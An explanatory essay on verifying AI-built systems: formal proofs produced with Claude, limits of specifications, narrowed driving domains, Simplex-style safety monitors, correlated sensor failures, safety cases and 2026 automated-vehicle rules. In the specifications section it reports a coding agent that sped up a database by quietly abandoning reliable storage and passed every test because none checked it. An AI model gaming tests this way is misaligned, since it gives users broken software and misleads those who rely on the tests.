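AI has greatly reduced the work of writing proofs. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reported the same day that all 175,187 modules had compiled and that independently written checkers had accepted the proof, one of them in less than half an hour. These checks showed that the proof was correct without anyone having to read it all.

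People still had to know what the formal proof established. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, certified the proof on four criteria, the first of which was that the formal statement was correct. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted that statement, which was part of a shared library. Two tools then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement. The Riemann hypothesis is an ideal case for formal proof because its statement is short, mathematicians agree on it, and it involves no assumptions about the physical world.

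Proofs about software are also becoming cheaper. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines. Such work used to take experts years, so most projects could not afford it. Car makers could use the same methods to prove that a braking module's code matches its specification.

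AI can also help verify neural networks. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude to write a verification tool in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 problems to the winner's 3,164. Better tools may extend proofs to larger networks, but they cannot prove that a network recognises pedestrians unless someone can state formally what a pedestrian looks like.

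Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. Their employer sells verification services, but examples from elsewhere support their argument. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a compression program with a short, exact requirement: decompressing a compressed file must return the original data. He also recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data reliably. The database passed every test because none of them covered reliable storage. A proof would not have helped if its specification had omitted the same requirement.

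Translating a requirement from ordinary language into a formal one can introduce further errors. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, give examples of AI changing the meaning of mathematical texts when translating them into Lean, so the proofs Lean accepted did not confirm the original arguments. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. Engineers don't need such an algorithm to translate one braking requirement, but someone who understands both roads and formal logic has to compare the translation with the original.

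Attempting a proof can help engineers find some mistakes in a specification. When the attempt fails, the proof tool may return a counterexample that reveals a missing condition. The original safe-distance formula in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety compared only the positions where two cars came to rest, so it overlooked collisions before the cars stopped. Trying to prove that the cars never touch would have exposed this error. It would not have shown whether the assumed braking rates were right for a particular road, because those rates depend on the tyres and the surface, which someone has to measure.

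## Limits on use, runtime checks and safety cases

If engineers cannot show that a machine is safe in every situation, they can reduce the number of situations it will meet. Separating it from other traffic reduces that number most. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a shuttle bus with its own track can do without sophisticated learned perception. However, the bus can only go where someone has paid to build a track.

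### Narrower domains and lower speeds

Driving more slowly is a cheaper restriction. Suppose a car takes half a second to respond to an obstacle, then slows by 8 metres per second every second on a dry road or by 2 on ice. Its perception software has to detect the obstacle at these distances or further away:

| Speed | Dry road | Ice | Time to drive 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 km/h | 35 m | 110 m | 8 minutes |
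| 54 km/h | 22 m | 64 m | 11 minutes |
| 36 km/h | 11 m | 30 m | 17 minutes |
| 18 km/h | 4 m | 9 m | 33 minutes |

Halving the speed from 72 to 36 km/h cuts the stopping distance on a dry road by more than two-thirds and makes any remaining collisions less severe, but it doubles the journey time. On a motorway, a car driving at 36 km/h would also be a hazard.

European law relies heavily on restrictions of this kind. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers driverless vehicles only in a predefined area, on a predefined route with fixed end points, or in automated valet parking, where a car parks itself. Manufacturers could register at most 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step toward lifting that limit, starting with valet parking, the narrowest of the three uses.

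A car that is parking itself may drive no faster than 30 km/h. Because this domain is small, the Commission requires the car to avoid all collisions with anything on or entering its path in the direction of travel, whereas the general rules cover only "reasonably foreseeable" collisions. The small domain also allows a short list of tests, which would be impossible for city streets. Testers place an object in eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp, and check that the car stops.

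The specification can be insufficient even in this domain. The manufacturer specifies the size of the test object, which represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking function can detect. If the manufacturer chooses a standing child, the listed tests do not show whether the car would stop for a toddler lying on the ground. The approval authority would have to think of that case and ask for an extra test.

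The 2022 regulation also requires a driverless vehicle to recognise the limits of its operational design domain, anticipate leaving it, and stop safely when it reaches the boundary. It must recognise conditions such as rain, snow, fog, light and road markings. The list omits smoke and flood water, though it is not exhaustive. Restricting the domain therefore replaces one perception problem with a usually easier one, since detecting heavy rain is simpler than driving safely in it.

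Limits on use make a system less useful, which can also make people less safe. If a robotaxi service closes whenever it rains hard, its customers may drive themselves in the same rain. The closure protects the company's safety record, but its effect on public safety depends on how safely those customers drive.

### A monitor that works: the geofenced drone

Engineers can also let a complex system act freely until a simpler one detects danger and takes over. The computer scientist Lui Sha developed this idea for control systems under the name Simplex. Engineers verify only the simple monitor and the backup controller it switches to, so the safety guarantee does not depend on the complex controller.

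Suppose a drone with a learned controller inspects crops and must stay above one field. A separate monitor reads the drone's position and speed from a conventional navigation system. At 15 metres per second, a drone that can slow by 3 metres per second every second needs 37.5 metres to stop. The engineers add 3 metres for a 0.2-second delay and 5 metres for position errors. If the drone flies towards the boundary at that speed and comes within 45.5 metres of it, the monitor hands control to an ordinary autopilot, which stops the drone.

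The calculation needs no camera and no training data. Even if the learned controller is badly wrong, the drone stays above the field, provided that the navigation is accurate and the wind is no stronger than the engineers assumed. Bloomfield and Rushby note that an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft, F3269-17, endorses this design. The design protects people outside the field, but a farm worker inside is safe only if someone keeps workers away or the drone has another safeguard.

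### A car has no such fence

A car's monitor needs the positions of nearby people to check whether the car is about to hit someone. If it takes those positions from the main driving system's list of objects, it will also miss any pedestrian missing from that list.

One solution is a separate emergency brake that uses radar and no machine learning, but its coverage is limited. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories, and a brake with forward-facing radar can prevent only some of them. Tests by the American Automobile Association found that current emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections.

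Simple monitors also intervene late and harshly. Suppose the main system correctly identifies an object on the road as an empty cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The automatic emergency brake detects only an obstruction and stops the car abruptly. To avoid this, the main system has to predict what will trigger the brake and sometimes choose a worse manoeuvre. Uber avoided this kind of conflict in its test car by switching off Volvo's automatic emergency brake.

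Even so, one argument for simple monitors is that a car about to crash can do little except brake or swerve, whatever the cause. A last-second monitor therefore does not need to identify the obstacle or determine why the main system missed it.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose layers of control, as in a nuclear power station. The plant's ordinary control system runs it efficiently, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds, and a highly assured shutdown system acts if both fail. In a car, the middle layer could be a second learned system that treats everything as an obstacle and keeps a safe margin around it. This system could change lanes to avoid the cardboard box before the emergency brake reacted. Its developers would not need strong evidence that it always works, because its purpose is to make emergency braking rare.

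They also suggest giving the car several simple monitors and switching between them. In dense traffic, a monitor that uses radar and brakes hard may be suitable. On a motorway, a monitor could use conventional image processing to look further ahead and reduce speed. Each monitor covers a small domain, which they call a "micro-ODD". The safety of the arrangement then depends on another component recognising which micro-ODD the car is in.

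### Two channels and shared failures

Engineers often hope that a second perception system will make failures extremely rare. If each system misses a pedestrian once in 10⁴ encounters and the failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10⁸ encounters.

Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a common cause, such as training data without people in yellow clothing. These shared failures occur at a rate of 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶. The other failures coincide by chance at a rate of (0.99 × 10⁻⁴)², or about 10⁻⁸, which is negligible by comparison. The pair therefore fails about 100 times as often as multiplying the two channels' failure rates would suggest.

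| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels miss the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| None | once in 100 million encounters |
| 0.1% | once in 9 million |
| 1% | once in 1 million |
| 10% | once in 100,000 |

Adding a third channel with the same common causes of failure would not reduce the failure rate below one in a million. A different kind of sensor may help more, because low sun that dazzles a camera has little effect on radar.

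Measuring the fraction of one channel's failures that the other shares takes as long as testing the pair directly, a problem Butler and Finelli also found with duplicated software. To conclude with 95% confidence that this fraction is below 1%, engineers need to observe 300 failures of one channel with none shared. At one failure per 10,000 encounters, that takes three million encounters.

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that perception systems can realistically be expected to fail independently, because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret. They ask whether any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels, as in the Cruise accident. They accept that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but they do not accept that anyone can predict by how much.

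### A monitor that uses learned information

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tried to make a verified monitor for cars less disruptive. They started from their earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which a conventional program searches lidar data for obstacles. The program is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, the program would be guaranteed to detect anything at least half a metre tall at 30 metres. A car that has to stop for such obstacles must therefore drive slowly enough to stop within 30 metres.

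The earlier monitor had no information about lanes, so it could stop the car for an obstacle beside its path. The new monitor takes lane boundaries from the learned driving system. It brakes fully for an obstacle in the car's own lane and only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane. Safety engineers usually don't let a monitor use unverified information, but Bansal and colleagues prove that doing so preserves the original guarantee if the learned function that supplies the information neither feeds into the obstacle detector nor depends on the detector.

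They tested this in a simulator by making the driving system ignore a parked obstacle, with ten runs for each combination of design and obstacle position:

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driving system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Earlier monitor | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| New monitor | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

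The car did not hit the obstacle in the next lane with any of the designs. The new monitor still slowed the car, and completed runs took about 15 seconds instead of 10.5.

In a second simulator, Bansal and colleagues tested communication in the other direction. The monitor sent the planning software information about the obstacle that the software had missed, so that it could find a way round it. The car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs instead of always making an emergency stop. The team has not yet combined both directions in one driving system.

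The guarantee holds only if obstacles are stationary or moving away from the car, the sensors work, and the lane boundaries are correct. The main tests took place in clear daylight without other traffic.

The independence condition also covers only how information flows through the software. In the tests, one network produced both the lane boundaries and the object detections from the same camera and lidar data, so one cause could make both wrong. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that when this happens, the new monitor protects less well than the earlier one. Suppose both outputs are wrong, and the lane error alone would cause an accident 20% of the time and the missed obstacle alone 90% of the time. By their formulas, the chance of an accident is 92% without a monitor and 20% with the earlier one. If the lane error misleads the new monitor half the time, the chance with that monitor is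 56%. They consider this case outside either design's guarantee, but whether the new monitor is safer overall depends on how often it occurs on real roads.

### Building a safety case

Restrictions and monitors reduce risk, but someone still has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A safety case sets out that argument as a hierarchy. The top claim, such as "the car is acceptably safe in this city", rests on narrower claims, which rest on test results, analyses and other evidence. A reviewer can then check at each step whether the lower claims, if true, would establish the one above.

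Researchers at the University of York have published two methods for autonomous systems. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, 2021) deals with a single learned component. Borg and colleagues used it for SMIRK's pedestrian recogniser. It has six stages, each of which produces part of the argument:

1. Define the component's role in the system and the safety requirement it has to support.
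2. Turn that requirement into measurable ones, such as SMIRK's limit on missed pedestrians.
3. Specify and collect the data, and justify that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Train the model and justify the choice of design.
5. Verify it with data that the developers did not use in training.
6. Install it in the system and check that it still meets its requirements there.

SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments, 2022) applies the same approach to the whole system. It starts with the operating context and hazardous scenarios, and covers what the system does when it leaves the context its designers assumed. An AMLAS argument can support one branch of this larger safety case. Neither method can guarantee that developers have considered every relevant scenario, but both require them to record their assumptions.

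The American standard UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case must address, including many pitfalls from earlier projects, and requires an independent assessment. It does not prescribe a design or a test that a car must pass. The list helps developers notice omissions, but it can contain only problems that somebody has already recognised.

### One claim from evidence to revision

UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds. Crossing a threshold casts doubt on a claim in the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that should stay at least one metre away from pedestrians. Passing closer harms nobody by itself, but it suggests that the claim "the car does not hit pedestrians" has weaker support than it seemed to have.

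In a hypothetical example, a company claims, based on simulations and track tests, that its cars pass within a metre of a pedestrian no more than once in 1,000 encounters. It then puts 100 cars on the road, and they pass pedestrians 200,000 times in the first month. At the claimed rate, no more than 200 of those passes should be within a metre, but the company counts 380.

Engineers first look for individual cars with unusual results. One car accounts for 60 of the close passes in only 2,000 encounters. Its lidar is misaligned, which is an ordinary fault, and the engineers repair it. The other 99 cars still have 320 close passes in 198,000 encounters, or 1.6 per 1,000.

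Next, the engineers sort the remaining events by location. Bus stops account for 5% of the encounters but 150 of the close passes, a rate of about 15 per 1,000 encounters. Everywhere else the rate is 0.9, which is within the limit. Video recordings show people stepping towards the kerb as a bus approaches, whereas the simulated people at bus stops in the original tests stood still.

The company now has to revise the safety case as well as the car. It withdraws the claim for bus stops and makes the cars drive more slowly past them. It restores the claim and removes the speed restriction only after it has added moving passengers to its tests, changed the prediction software, and collected new evidence. It also checks whether other claims relied on the assumption that waiting people stand still, for instance at school gates.

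A count of close passes to pedestrians can miss cases if the car measures the distances itself, because the car records no close pass when its perception software fails to detect a pedestrian at all. The company therefore needs another source of information, such as people reviewing a random sample of video.

Commercial aviation shows that systematic monitoring can improve safety. Airlines and manufacturers report incidents as well as accidents, investigators look for causes, and regulators order repairs or ground a fleet, as the American regulator did with the 737 MAX. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating and some repairs are imperfect. The benefit would be smaller for cars if most of the unexpected hazards they encounter are of kinds that never recur.

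### Standards and law in late 2026

Two recent ISO documents connect this work to the older standards for road vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the ideas of functional safety and the safety of the intended function to AI components, and covers data sets and the safety argument. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating complete automated driving systems at levels 3 and 4. Both are voluntary unless a regulator or a customer requires them.

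The main legal change of 2026 came on 24 June, when the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, show that its test methods are credible, demonstrate that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor its vehicles after deployment. In a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group's co-chair explains that the rules rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

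The forum adopted the same requirements in two legal forms, which Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and EU members, and they recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to adopt it.

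The binding version is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties object. Until then, the EU's 2022 regulation remains the main European rule for driverless vehicles. It requires "operational safety", which it defines much as ISO defines the safety of the intended function, including foreseeable misuse and hazards "without system faults".

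Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

The United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts mainly through investigations and recalls once they are on the road. In January it asked for comments on the draft global rules. Countries in the agreement are expected to start incorporating the rules into national law or explain in writing why they cannot, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). NHTSA also wants to renew its order on crash reporting for three years and describes the new requirements as less burdensome. States can impose their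 own conditions, as California did when it suspended Cruise's permits.

China helped draft the global rules and is preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed requirements for levels 3 and 4. These standards will also strengthen user training to prevent misuse, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that drafting was complete and the approval process had begun by late June. The Chinese standards will include standardised test scenarios, so they may rely less on each manufacturer's own safety argument than the UN rules do.

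### How safe is safe enough

All these rules need a standard for acceptable risk, and most base it on human drivers. The UN rules require a car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" driver, which is a stricter standard than the average driver. This standard is also hard to measure, because nobody keeps separate crash statistics for careful drivers. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, objects that the comparison is insufficient without objective criteria.

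GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) lists a British proposal under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the standard and could use either a reference driver or a behaviour-based approach. For instance, one manufacturer might simulate how quickly a careful driver would brake for a child, while another might show that its car slows down near parked vehicles. The two methods could lead to different conclusions about the same car.

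There is a strong argument for a modest standard. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If automated cars drove a tenth of all miles, with half the death rate per mile of human-driven cars, about 2,000 people would die on those miles instead of 4,000. Waiting a year for a better car would therefore mean about 2,000 more deaths.

Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, took the opposite view, saying that "a ratio of ten-to-one is nowhere near good enough". Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and he thought even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the target could plausibly be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 68% of American adults also wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary ones.

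These are reasons to expect public anger, which could end a service that was saving lives. They do not show that a car with a tenth of the human death rate is unacceptable in itself. A target of a hundredth of the human rate would also be impossible to check in practice, since by the rule of three, confirming it would take 27.5 billion miles without a death.

A more serious problem is that any comparison of totals ignores who is at risk. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 60 car occupants and 40 pedestrians, and automated cars driving the same distance would kill 20 occupants and 50 pedestrians. The total falls from 100 to 70, but walking becomes more dangerous. The EU regulation defines unreasonable risk by the "overall level of risk" to occupants and other road users, so these cars could count as free of unreasonable risk. It also prohibits giving the protection of people inside the vehicle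 priority over the protection of those outside, but it sets no separate limit on the risk to pedestrians.

British safety law combines a modest starting point with a duty to keep improving. Under the principle "as low as reasonably practicable", a risk must first be tolerable, and the operator must then keep reducing it until the cost of further measures would far outweigh the benefit. For robotaxis, the starting point could be that they are at least as safe as a careful human driver and leave no group of road users worse off than before. A company could not then leave a known weakness unfixed just because its overall record was good.

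### Arguments written after the decision

The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to sell the product. They may start from the conclusion that the product is safe and look for evidence to support it. If managers have already made a decision, a tidy diagram of claims can then make it look like the result of an analysis.

The best-known example is a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before the accident, had missed serious dangers that a careful analysis would have revealed. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

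Consumer Reports sees a similar risk in the American system of self-certification. It warns that if NHTSA adopted safety cases without independent evaluation, they could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough. It wants the agency or outside experts to check the claims, and companies to report the miles their cars drive.

There is little comparative evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents, and the Nimrod disaster alone does not show that they generally do harm. The Nimrod's reviewers could at least trace the mistakes because the argument was written down. A safety case is most dangerous when no result could count against its conclusion. A company can reduce this danger by setting its thresholds before it sees the results, and by stating which results would make it restrict or withdraw its cars. Bloomfield and Rushby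 also want reviewers to search for doubts that would overturn the argument.

Under the UN Regulation, an approval authority will review each safety case, so the authority needs enough expertise and access to data to challenge the manufacturer. An American company that follows the same rules voluntarily will have no such reviewer unless it hires one or NHTSA creates the role.
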